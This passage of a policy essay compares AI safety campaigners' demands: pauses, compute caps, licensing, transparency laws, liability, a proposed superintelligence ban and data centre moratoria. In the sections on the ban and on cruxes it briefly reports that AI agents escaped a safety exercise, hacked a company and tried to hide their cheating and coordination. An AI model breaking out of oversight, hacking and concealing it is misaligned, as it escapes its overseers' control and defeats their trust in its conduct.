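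The country would then propose a treaty. Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft, with articles on monitoring, emergency plans and negotiations for an international organisation. It would also require states to ban human-level AI. Its third article says the thresholds will have to fall as training methods improve, so the treaty would need regular revision to keep working.

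Enforcement would depend on governments knowing where the chips are. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 policy paper suggested that chips could contain software that alerts regulators to large unauthorised training runs. It also recommended that sellers of advanced hardware and cloud computing check their customers' identities, because Chinese companies were already evading American export controls by renting chips they could not buy.

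ControlAI's current campaign puts a ban on superintelligence first. A plan it published in 2024 aimed to prevent superintelligence for twenty years through licensing and limits on compute. A compute limit is easier to define than superintelligence, but it's harder to explain to the public why 10^24 operations are acceptable and 10^25 are not.

### Permission before training or release

Several groups want developers to get permission before training or releasing a powerful model. The Future of Life Institute proposed that independent auditors certify general-purpose models before release, and in October 2023 it published a joint letter on AI licensing with Encode Justice, a youth group. The developer would have to show that it had reduced the risks and disclose any that remained. The institute also wanted governments to require a risk assessment before a developer could access large amounts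 of computing power, so that the check came before training.

Some campaigners want AI developers to bear the burden of proof on safety. AI companies' safety policies mostly use dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something harmful, such as helping to make a biological weapon. If the tests find nothing alarming, development continues. Miotti argues that this gets the burden of proof backwards, because nobody has a complete list of dangerous capabilities or reliable tests for them, so a clean result might only mean that the testers missed something. He wants developers to provide positive evidence of safety, as builders of nuclear reactors must. PauseAI takes the same view in its 2026 campaign and puts the burden of proof on "the people doing the building".

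Regulators can ask this of a reactor because engineers can estimate how often its parts fail. For AI, Miotti suggests that companies might have to show that a model cannot deceive people on its own, or that bypassing its safeguards would cost more than, say, $100,000. But he concedes that experts do not know how to show that an advanced system is safe. If that's still true, a strict licensing rule would be a ban in practice, because no developer could qualify. Campaigners who want a ban would welcome that, but a legislator who thought they were voting for testing might not. A looser rule that only required a model to pass the available tests would be easier to satisfy, but would give regulators much less leverage.

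### Transparency laws and audits

American states have gone furthest with transparency, which requires companies to publish what they are doing about risk but lets them decide whether to develop a model. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times Miotti's cap. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects whistleblowers, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

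New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. It has similar requirements but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office to oversee them. The legislature's original bill would also have forbidden a company to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Campaigners won a reporting deadline that is easy to check, but the final version dropped the ban, which could have stopped a release.

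A published plan is more useful if someone outside the company checks whether the company follows it. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Illinois legislators took up audits in SB 315. Auditors can check a company against its own plan or against an outside standard. A company with a weak plan could pass the first kind of audit every year. The Future of Life Institute wanted outside benchmarks for weapons risks and unethical behaviour, with certification before release, which would make an audit much more like a licence.

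### Liability

Liability would let companies train and release what they liked, but would make them pay for the damage. The Future of Life Institute proposed *strict* liability for the developers of general-purpose models. Under the usual rule, a person harmed by a product has to show that the maker was careless, which is hard when even the maker doesn't fully understand how its system works. Under strict liability, the person would only have to show that the system caused the harm. The institute also wanted liability to be "joint and several" in some cases, so that a victim could collect the full amount from either the developer or the company that deployed the system. PauseAI's narrower version would make developers liable for crimes that people commit using their systems.

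A legislature can pass a strict liability law for AI, and courts already apply strict liability to ordinary products. The European Union has revised its product liability rules to cover software, including AI, from December 2026. The revised rules let people claim compensation for injuries and damaged property without proving carelessness, but they don't cover every kind of harm that the Future of Life Institute listed.

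Courts act after the harm, which is a problem for someone worried about superintelligence. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters a trillion-dollar disaster much less than it should, and extinction would leave no one to compensate. Liability is much more effective at deterring fraud, discrimination and accidents. Supporters could fairly reply that a company that has to pay for small failures will probably build better safeguards against large ones too, but this effect is indirect.

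### Which demands are clear?

Several of these demands are clear or could easily be made clear, but the movement has no single shared demand. The Future of Life Institute alone has campaigned for a six-month pause, seven policies for governments and an open-ended prohibition. On 17 September 2026, Stop the AI Race made four demands at one march in San Francisco. According to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026), the protesters wanted the mayor and supervisors to declare a local AI state of emergency, companies to pause until safeguards were stronger, governments to agree a treaty, and employees to quit.

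Petitions can make just as many demands. WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) makes six specific demands of the European Union, including proof of safety, transparency, legal responsibility and human control. It asks twice for a temporary pause, with different end conditions. One pause would last until companies can prove to independent evaluators that their systems are safe, and the other until a global treaty has been drafted. Governments could draft a treaty before any company had proved its systems safe. Ekō's *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026) seeks a million signatures for a future in which "technology serves people", a goal that doesn't specify any action for lawmakers to take.

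PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), alongside trade unions and Christian organisations. The Future of Life Institute sums up the coalition's demand as AI that serves humanity, "not the reverse". That demand fits in a sentence but would fail the other three tests. Freeze AI Now had a shorter slogan and its own list of partners, while other campaigners want data centre moratoria. The Decoder points out that the industry's Pacing the Frontier letter doesn't call for a pause.

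These demands can be seen as a series of steps. A promise from chief executives could make a treaty easier to negotiate, a treaty would probably need a compute threshold, and a national compute cap would need the reporting rules that transparency laws have begun to create. PauseAI describes its demands partly in this way. But campaigners haven't agreed on the order, or on whether to work through companies or governments. A company can comply with SB 53 while training models as fast as it can, so winning a transparency law doesn't mean the movement is closer to a pause.

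The table scores each demand on the four tests of legibility. "Partly" for the target usually means that one party could begin but others would have to join. For visibility, it means that outsiders could see the law or treaty but couldn't easily tell whether developers were complying. Some scores are debatable. A strict reader might score the transparency laws lower because of their definition of catastrophic risk, and Stop the AI Race's original demand scores well partly because it asks only for a promise.

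Transparency is the only demand that gets a clear "yes" on all four questions, and it is the one that American states have made law. That fits the idea that clear demands succeed, but publishing a plan is also a much smaller burden on a company than stopping a training run.

| Demand | Fits in one sentence | Names a target able to act | Outsiders can see the result | Agreed scope | Status in late 2026 |
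|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause (Future of Life Institute) | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Labs did not grant it in 2023 |
| Global pause treaty (PauseAI) | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No treaty |
| Promise to pause if rivals do (Stop the AI Race) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Sympathetic answers from Hassabis and the Anthropic Institute |
| Pause if safety institutes find unacceptable risk (Existential Risk Observatory) | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Proposal only |
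| Ban on superintelligence until consensus and public buy-in (Future of Life Institute) | Yes | No | Partly | No | 134,015 signatures |
| US–China treaty banning superintelligence (Stop the AI Race) | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Trump opposed global AI rules in November |
| Detailed international agreement (MIRI) | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Draft only |
| Global compute cap (Miotti) | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Proposal only |
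| Proof of safety before training or release (PauseAI, Miotti) | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Not in SB 53 or the RAISE Act |
| Published safety plans and incident reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Law in California; New York's takes effect in January 2027 |
| Independent audits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Vetoed in California in 2024; taken up in Illinois's SB 315 |
| Strict liability (Future of Life Institute) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | EU rules cover software from December 2026 |

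## Why is one simple AI safety demand hard to find?

Transparency laws are clear but let companies keep training larger models, while stronger demands, such as a ban on superintelligence, are unclear in scope. A demand that is both clear and strong is hard to find for three reasons. Policies that would have worked a few years ago may not work now, lawmakers have no settled definition of superintelligence, and people who fear it disagree about whether to stop work on frontier models now, later or not at all.

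### Demands that go out of date

In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), the policy writer Anton Leicht argued that AI safety groups should not try to build a popular movement. One reason he gives is that people commit to a movement's specific demands and judge it by its progress on them. Changing a demand can then feel like a betrayal, and arguments about a new direction often end in splits.

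This would be a serious problem for AI safety if Leicht is right that nobody yet knows which policies will work, and that the answer keeps changing. A threshold for training compute works best when a model's abilities come mostly from one large training run, and less well if companies get much of their improvement from extra training afterwards or from letting a model do more computation for each answer. Limits on American companies also do less good if Chinese models are nearly as capable. Leicht concluded that a movement built around a pause at GPT-4's level, or around a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, would already be stuck with an unworkable demand.

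A fixed compute threshold can become outdated quickly. Suppose a model needs 10^26 FLOP to train today, and better methods cut the compute needed for the same abilities to a third every year. Training a model with those abilities would take about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP after two years and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. On ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, training time would fall from nearly four months to about four days over those three years. A law against training above 10^25 FLOP would stop covering the model after a little over two years, though the model would be just as dangerous.

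The real rate is uncertain. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in early 2025 that the improvement was about fourfold a year. The table applies these rates to the same model.

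| Yearly improvement in training efficiency | FLOP needed after three years | Time until a 10^25 threshold misses the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times (halving every 14 months) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| 2.8 times (halving every 8 months) | 4.4 × 10^24 | 2.2 years |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 4 times | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.7 years |
| 5.3 times (halving every 5 months) | 6.8 × 10^23 | 1.4 years |

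Epoch AI's estimate covers models up to 2023 and measures how well they predict text, so it leaves out gains from the later stages of training that Leicht mentions. Those gains would make the threshold go out of date sooner.

The most direct reply is to build the adjustment into the demand, as Miotti's draft treaty does. American legislators have tried a version of this in Senate bill S. 2938. According to Congress Docket, a site that summarises bills, it defines an advanced AI system as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, but lets the Secretary of Energy change that definition by rule if Congress approves. The number would stay current only if Congress acted every year or two. A falling threshold would also reach ever smaller developers. If training efficiency improved threefold each year, the compute needed for today's 10^26 model would drop to 10^22, the bottom of the range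 that MIRI wants to monitor, in a little over eight years. An adjustable cap could therefore work for several years, but probably not indefinitely.

Another reply is that a crowd doesn't have to set the number. Campaigners can ask for a pause until developers show that their systems are safe, and leave specialists to work out and revise the threshold. Californians campaigned for smoke-free workplaces while legislators rewrote the clauses of AB 13 several times. PauseAI dropped GPT-4 from the wording of its main demand within two years of the model's release. But a small organisation can edit its website much more easily than a movement of millions can change its demand, and the AI marches in London and San Francisco drew only hundreds of people. Leicht's prediction remains untested on a large AI movement.

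Leaving the details to specialists also has a drawback, as Leicht explains. Politicians respond to a movement because they hope its supporters will reward them at the next election. If supporters want only "AI regulation", a politician can earn that reward with a law that does little about safety. The House did something similar in 1983, when it passed a freeze resolution that let negotiators decide when and how to freeze.

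Leicht compares AI safety with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different reasons behind a single policy. He thought AI safety had no goal that large, and that its smaller demands, such as protection for whistleblowers, would not mobilize many people. The first claim weakened within weeks, when the Future of Life Institute published its October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. That demand is at least as ambitious as leaving the European Union and doesn't depend on how companies train their models.

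Leicht would prefer a collection of narrow groups, each with its own issue, such as workers worried about their jobs or artists worried about copyright. He points to the youth group Encode as a model, since it has made progress on laws against child sexual abuse material. Such groups could make very clear demands that they wouldn't need to revise every year. But a law on abuse material does almost nothing to prevent losing control of superintelligence, so his advice is good mainly for people whose concerns are already narrow.

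### Defining what to ban

A ban on superintelligence could last longer than a compute threshold, but a law has to say what counts as superintelligence. The most developed American attempt is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, and Greg Casar, a Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it on 23 September 2026. Sanders's Senate office had announced the plan on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

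The sponsors' own descriptions of what the ban covers differ. An early one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, as well as systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The release that accompanied the bill, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". According to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), the bill's text covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. Each version also separately covers systems able to disempower humanity.

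| Version | Comparison with humans | Breadth | Do current models qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early summary | Matches or exceeds | A broad range of domains or tasks | Quite possibly |
| Release of 23 September | Exceeds | Most domains | Probably not, if the comparison is with experts |
| Bill text, as Stan reports it | Exceeds | Most domains or tasks | Depends on which tasks count |

With the word "match", the early summary would have banned AGI under the name of superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that people generally use "superintelligence" for something beyond AGI, which would equal human reasoning. The phrase "a broad range" makes the definition looser still, because a prosecutor could list programming, mathematics, translation and law exams, and current models are at least as good as most people at all four. The government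 could then argue that the ban already covered GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on the day Sanders's office announced the bill.

"Exceeds" and "most" together set a higher bar, but a court would still have to decide which humans to compare a model with. Today's best models probably do better than an average adult on most written tests. They are much less likely to outperform specialists in most fields, especially at work that takes months or depends on dealing with other people. The bill's phrase "domains or tasks" is also unclear, since medicine is one domain but contains thousands of tasks. A model could outperform humans at most of those tasks and still be unable to do a doctor's job.

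OpenAI's definition of AGI, which covers most economically valuable work, is close to the release's wording. A company that announced it had met this definition, perhaps to impress investors, would come close to admitting to a crime under the bill.

The clause about modification also matters, because anyone who can remove a model's safeguards or connect it to better tools may bring out abilities that the developer's tests missed. A ban without the clause could allow the sale of a nearly finished superintelligence. But a developer can't know in advance every modification that other people will find easy. Neither the release nor Stan's account of the text includes the clause.

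The ban's danger criterion avoids comparisons with humans, but nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity. A regulator would have to rely on smaller signs, some of which the bill lists as "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Current models may already show at least one of them. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that when OpenAI agents escaped a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, they also tried to hide their cheating and coordination.

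Reports disagree on what happens to a system with these characteristics. Roll Call describes a ban, while Stan has self-modification as a warning sign for the new regulator to watch for. The two would have very different effects on today's companies. Casar told reporters that the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", which Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* explains as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. A company might escape that definition by keeping a few engineers involved. (President Trump has muddied the vocabulary further by telling his administration to call all AI "super intelligence".)

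Vague definitions are a bigger problem in criminal law than on a placard. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which presumably means dissolution. Sanders and Casar compare these penalties with the ones for illegally developing nuclear weapons, but inspectors can recognise a nuclear weapon more easily than a banned AI system. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people couldn't tell what it forbids.

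The best answer to this is that much of the bill doesn't depend on the definition of superintelligence. The bill would pause work on advanced AI, which its sponsors define as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call reports that firms would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before release. Developers can already tell whether the pause would cover them, and officials with expert advisers could judge the hard cases before anyone built the system.

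So the bill uses a clear number for the temporary measure but an unclear definition for the permanent one. The number, 10^25, is the one Leicht called unworkable a year earlier. It works well for campaigners who want to stop frontier development at once, because any model near the frontier is far above it. It will work less well for the charters unless the department or Congress keeps lowering it.

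Some people at the companies accept the ban even though its boundaries are unclear. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, quotes a researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind in support. The definition can easily lose precision, as it does in this report, which describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability" but leaves out "most domains". By that description, it isn't obvious why a chess program would be legal.

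### Stopping now, later or not at all

Better drafting can't produce a single demand if campaigners disagree about what would help. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, had earlier called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

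People worried about AI have had a version of this argument since 2023. Some wanted a conditional pause, triggered by danger. Regulators would test each model, perhaps for its ability to copy itself to other computers and keep itself running. If the model completed most of the steps in a test most of the time, the developer would have to stop making it more capable until it could show that the risk was under control. Supporters expected this to meet less opposition than an immediate halt, because no company would have to give up anything it was already doing. They thought most people could agree that nobody should build a very dangerous system, and the argument would then be about at what point a system becomes dangerous.

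Supporters of a conditional pause conceded that an unconditional pause was simpler. A campaign gets only a few words of the public's attention, so even a small difference in complexity matters a lot. A rule with fewer parts is also harder to cheat on. Some supporters of a conditional pause opposed public campaigning because they expected a mass movement to simplify the demand to an immediate pause. They feared that companies and politicians would then put their effort into looking safe.

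On the other side, campaigners for an unconditional pause wanted a worldwide halt to frontier development until it was safe to continue. They thought "Pause AI" was hard to misread in a harmful way, whereas "align AI" takes a long explanation and "regulate AI" could mean almost anything. The slogan also puts the burden of proof on companies. They argued that campaigners could start immediately because their job was to show what people wanted the law to achieve, and others could write the clauses.

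The claim that "pause" is hard to misread looks too optimistic. Politicians reinterpreted "freeze" within three years, and the Future of Life Institute moved from a pause of at least six months to one that might last for years. The opposing claim, that conditions are too complicated for a crowd, also looks weaker. Stop the AI Race has marched behind a one-sentence condition, although that condition concerns rivals, which are easier to explain than test results.

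A worldwide shutdown also differs from a proposal that its supporters call a *controlled takeoff*. "Takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from roughly human abilities to far beyond them. Under a shutdown, nobody could do frontier development, though people might still run existing models that seemed safe. Under a controlled takeoff, governments would let frontier research continue slowly and carefully, and researchers would use the AI systems, under tight control, to help solve alignment.

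Many people consider a shutdown politically impossible and the controlled version realistic. Advocates of a shutdown reply that both plans begin with the same huge step, getting the world's governments to move the most advanced chips to places where inspectors can monitor them. They argue that leaders who had agreed to this would already be taking AI far more seriously than they do today, so a full stop might not be much harder to win.

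They also think simplicity would help officials enforce the agreement. "No large training runs" is an easy rule to check and an obvious one for rivals to settle on. A controlled takeoff needs an international body that can keep telling safer training runs from more dangerous ones for years, without companies capturing it or officials using approvals to do favours. A shutdown should therefore be compared with a controlled takeoff that works, not one that only slows things down while officials approve nearly everything. A shutdown isn't completely simple either. If it also banned research into better training methods, officials would have to decide whether work on understanding existing models counted.

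Ease of enforcement is a better argument for simplicity than the usual one about slogans. Los Angeles inspectors could enforce the smoking ban by looking for people smoking. Their job would have been much harder if the law had allowed "safe" cigarettes. But this argument is about what happens after a campaign wins. It doesn't show that voters or leaders would find a shutdown easier to accept, and a full stop would require companies and governments to give up more than a controlled takeoff would.

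### The cruxes

People in these camps could agree on nearly all the facts above and still want different things. Their choice depends mostly on five questions.

- Will tests give enough warning? A conditional pause depends on the trigger working before a model becomes too dangerous to stop. Its supporters say regulators could set the trigger very low, so that even modest abilities would set it off. Critics answer that nobody knows where the danger starts, so it is wiser to stop well short of it. The Hugging Face attack gives each side something, because the agents revealed dangerous behaviour during a safety exercise, but only by breaking out of it.
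- Does safety research need stronger models? If researchers learn most from studying powerful systems, a pause in 2023 would have left them studying GPT-4. If the missing piece is theory, or careful thinking without commercial pressure, an early pause gives them more useful time.
- What happens when the pause ends? Training methods could go on improving during a compute limit, so the first large run afterwards might produce a sudden jump in ability. Researchers call this stored-up potential an *overhang*. Supporters of a pause suggest raising the limit in small scheduled steps, or restricting chip production. Supporters of a controlled takeoff think a shutdown would eventually collapse, as leaders changed or someone hid a data centre, and the world would then rush through the dangerous stage anyway.
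- Would governments keep their word? Some sceptics expect any ban on private research to push the work into secret government projects, where safety researchers would have less influence. Others point out that cheating threatens a controlled takeoff as well, and that small secret teams that couldn't publish or sell their work would move more slowly than today's industry.
- Will support grow as AI gets more alarming? In 2023 supporters of a conditional pause expected that clearer evidence of danger would make a longer pause possible later. The insiders' letter of 2026 fits that prediction, but Trump's refusal to restrain AI doesn't. Others replied that a treaty takes years to negotiate, so governments had to start at once even if the pause itself came later.

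The last point narrows the practical gap, because someone who wants a pause in two years and someone who wants one today should both want negotiations to begin now. The questions about warning and about safety research are harder to set aside. They concern the behavior of AI systems that nobody has built yet, and a campaigner's answers determine whether an early pause looks like a sensible margin or a waste of the time available.

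Some campaigners think their colleagues could at least agree on what to say. People who would prefer a shutdown but consider it impossible often ask only for caution, and a politician who might have supported a shutdown then hears that caution is enough. If these people first said they would prefer a shutdown and then explained their second choice, the movement would look less divided. This would not remove the disagreement with people who sincerely believe that a shutdown would make things worse.

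The shutdown and the controlled takeoff both require governments to know where the computer chips are, so a register of chips may be the best candidate for a common demand. Because inspectors can count chips, the demand would be clearer in scope than a ban on superintelligence, and it would not depend on deciding which models count as human-level. But several governments would still have to act together, and it's hard to imagine many people marching for a chip register.

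## Can data centres serve as a concrete target?

Data centres already draw crowds of opponents. In September 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, population about 8,000, to oppose a billion-dollar data centre reportedly meant for Meta. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* reports that more than a hundred spoke against the project and the meeting ran past 2 am.

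The demand "No data centre on this site" easily passes the tests of legibility. The site has an address and an owner, and the owner usually needs a permit or rezoning, which a few local officials can refuse. According to Tom's Hardware's *Local political revolts threaten to derail US data center projects*, the San Marcos city council voted in February 2026 to reject the rezoning that a 200-megawatt data centre needed. Anyone can attend such a vote and see the result.

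Scope is harder to define when a demand covers a whole city, state or country, because a law has to specify which buildings count. Lawmakers and voters have set quite different criteria.

| Measure | What it covers | How it ends | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal bill (Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez) | Sites that develop or run AI models "at scale", and many others above 20 megawatts | When Congress passes laws that meet a list of conditions | Introduced in March 2026 |
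| Maine bill | Sites of 20 megawatts or more | Expires in late 2027 | Governor vetoed it in April 2026 |
| New York executive order | Sites of 50 megawatts or more | One year, while the state writes standards | In force since July 2026 |
| Local measure in Kansas | Sites using over 100,000 gallons of water a day | Ten years, unless voters reverse it | Passed in November 2026 |

### The Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill

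U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) on 25 March, six months before his bill to ban superintelligence. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June. The act would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres from the day it became law.

The start of this moratorium is much clearer than its end. Before it could end, Congress would have to pass laws ensuring, among other things, that AI products have federal approval before release and don't threaten "the future of humanity", that workers share in the gains from AI, and that new data centres don't raise electricity bills or harm the environment. Legislators could argue for decades about whether any law ensures all that. But one of the new laws must also expressly end the moratorium, so in practice it would last until Congress had the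 votes to end it.

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* calls the bill a pause to the development of AI "to ensure the safety of humanity". That overstates its effect, since companies could go on training models in the data centres they already have. But the bill would slow them more than a simple building ban, because its rule on upgrades would presumably stop owners from refitting old sites with better chips. It would also forbid exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws, so companies couldn't easily move their projects abroad. When the sponsors announced the bill, Associated Press' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described it as unlikely to advance in either chamber.

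### Local and state moratoria

Local governments have been far quicker to act. In June 2026 Seattle became the largest American city to halt data centre construction, and Spokane and Pierce County, which contains Tacoma, followed. On 4 October hundreds of people attended 19 events across Washington State to demand a statewide moratorium. Evan Sutton, one of the organisers, told Common Dreams that a halt in Seattle might push developers into the surrounding county, and a county halt might push them into the rest of the state. Spokane already had an example of this, a 1,000-megawatt project planned for Airway Heights, just outside the area that the city's moratorium covers.

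New York became the first state with a data centre moratorium on 14 July, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order. Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026) reports that the state will issue no new discretionary environmental permits for large data centres unless the application was already complete. The effect may be small. Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026), a critical account, cites a Pew count of only six data centres in planning in the state in February. However, Reuters reports that in May more than 12 gigawatts of very large electricity users, including data centres, were waiting to connect to the state's grid.

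Texas matters more because so many companies are building data centres there. Its governor, Greg Abbott, ordered a pause on new grid connections during an audit, then lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised an immediate statewide moratorium.

On 3 November voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centres, the largest such wave on record according to Montminy's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). At least 33 places voted to keep data centres out, and The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) found only one clear win for the industry, in Harwood, North Dakota. According to Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026), 12 of 34 newly elected governors (35%) support bans or moratoria. That doesn't prove the issue won them their seats, and the Associated Press's *AI Data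 Centers Took a Beating* (2026) notes that data centres weren't among the top concerns for most voters.

### Counting blocked projects

Most of the figures in the news come from Data Center Watch, a project of the consultancy 10a Labs, which sells advice on political risk to data centre developers. 10a Labs has no stake in the campaigns, but it has a commercial reason to make the risk look serious. The project's researchers search local news, government filings, petitions and social media. Exponent (2025) reports that they used both language models and human analysts for the first report.

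The number of data centre projects that local opposition blocked or stalled rose quickly and then fell. Data Center Watch counted at least 48, worth $156 billion, in 2025. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) gives at least 75, worth about $130 billion, for the first three months of 2026 alone. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) has the latest figures, for the second quarter.

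A project counted as "blocked" in these totals may still return, because the term covers any project that officials refused or that the developer withdrew in response to opposition. Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, counted $18 billion as blocked, of which $14 billion was a single project in Arizona. The developer, Tract, withdrew it in May 2024 and three months later announced a similar one nearby with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch counts the second proposal as a separate project, so the first stays on the list as a win for its opponents. DC Blox, the developer of another "blocked" project, returned to the same site in Virginia with a smaller building.

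"Delayed" is an even looser term. The first report counts a $3 billion Virginia project as delayed, although the county had already approved it, because it needed a substation and power lines that opponents might fight. Data Center Watch also warns that blaming local opposition alone is an oversimplification, since projects also depend on power supplies and the market.

Heatmap Pro, a research service, counts only cancellations caused by local opposition. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports that it counted 25 in 2025, up from six in 2024, and Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026) reports more than 20 in the first quarter of 2026. Two counts with different methods both show opposition growing fast, so the trend is probably real even if the dollar totals are inflated.

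### Would a halt slow frontier training?

Neighbours mostly oppose data centres for reasons other than AI. Almost two-thirds of the speakers at Howell Township mentioned water, and a Heatmap analysis found that water was the reason for local opposition cited most often in press reports. Electricity bills and noise are also common complaints. According to Understanding AI, the worry about water is exaggerated but the worry about electricity is better founded.

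A developer can answer complaints like these without training a smaller model. It could recycle its cooling water, pay for its own power lines and build further from houses. This doesn't always work. Tom's Hardware reports that companies have built gas plants on site to spare the local grid, and that residents then protest about the fumes. The New York order encourages this kind of bargain by directing officials to draw up guidance on developers paying into a community fund for things like childcare and energy bills, and on giving unions a say over hiring. A moratorium gives officials leverage, but those who hold the permits have been using it to get local benefits, none of which concerns the safety of AI models. Under the Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill, lawmakers would use the halt to bargain for safety rules, but only Congress could make that trade.

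The size limits also come from worries about the grid. Suppose each chip does 10^15 operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling. A data centre just under New York's 50-megawatt limit could hold about 36,000 of these chips. At full speed, they would take about 32 days to do 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's transparency law. At a more realistic third of full speed, they would take about three months. So New York's order would allow someone to build a new site that could train a model California treats as potentially catastrophic, though the biggest developers would want a much larger site.

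Local halts may not slow frontier training. In Saline, Michigan, residents voted against a $16 billion data centre and construction began weeks later, Fortune reports. Where opponents do succeed, the developer may go elsewhere, as Tract did. Digital Realty, a data centre company, told Reuters that New York's halt would probably push investment out of the state, and Sid Jha, who runs a climate risk company, makes the same prediction in Higgins's *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions*. The largest technology companies still expected to spend $745 billion on infrastructure in 2026. A company short of computing power would also probably delay a new product before it delayed training its best model.

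But developers have fewer places to move to than before. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists governments that paused construction before anyone had applied to build, including Santa Fe County, New Mexico, for 18 months, and Independence County, Arkansas, through 2031. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a moratorium after Google proposed a data centre in a neighbouring town across the state line. The biggest sites also need so much power that most locations are already ruled out. Dagens PS's *Motståndet mot datacenter växer*, a Swedish report, says that American banks now look closely at local support and permits before they lend, so even a fight that the developer wins could make the next loan harder to get.

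Many projects are running late. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports a February estimate by Sightline Climate, a research firm, that 30% to 50% of the 140 projects due in 2026 would slip. Goldman Sachs expects only about 60% of the capacity planned for next year to open on time. But Sightline blames power constraints and shortages of grid equipment as well as local opposition, and nobody has separated how much each contributes. It is similarly hard to tell how many coal plants the Sierra Club closed and how many cheap gas would have closed anyway.

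Goldman Sachs expects US data centres' demand for electricity to grow from 31 gigawatts in 2025 to 66 in 2027, or about 46% a year. The projects that Heatmap Pro counted as cancelled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts. By a rough calculation, if all of them had been due by 2027 and none moved elsewhere, losing them would set the industry back a little over two months at that rate of growth. The larger disruptions of 2026 might add several more months, depending on how many of those projects are only delayed.

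Local halts have so far done little to slow frontier training. Their effects are also delayed. Data centres typically take 12 to 18 months to build, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), so refusing a permit today won't affect the models that companies train this winter. A moratorium in Texas would matter much more than one in New York, and a national one that covered upgrades would matter more than either, though it has little chance of passing.

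### When the neighbours win

Understanding AI raises a different worry, that people who stop a data centre in their own neighbourhood "may not stay engaged with larger questions" about AI. If so, the wider campaign would lose some of its most active supporters with each local win.

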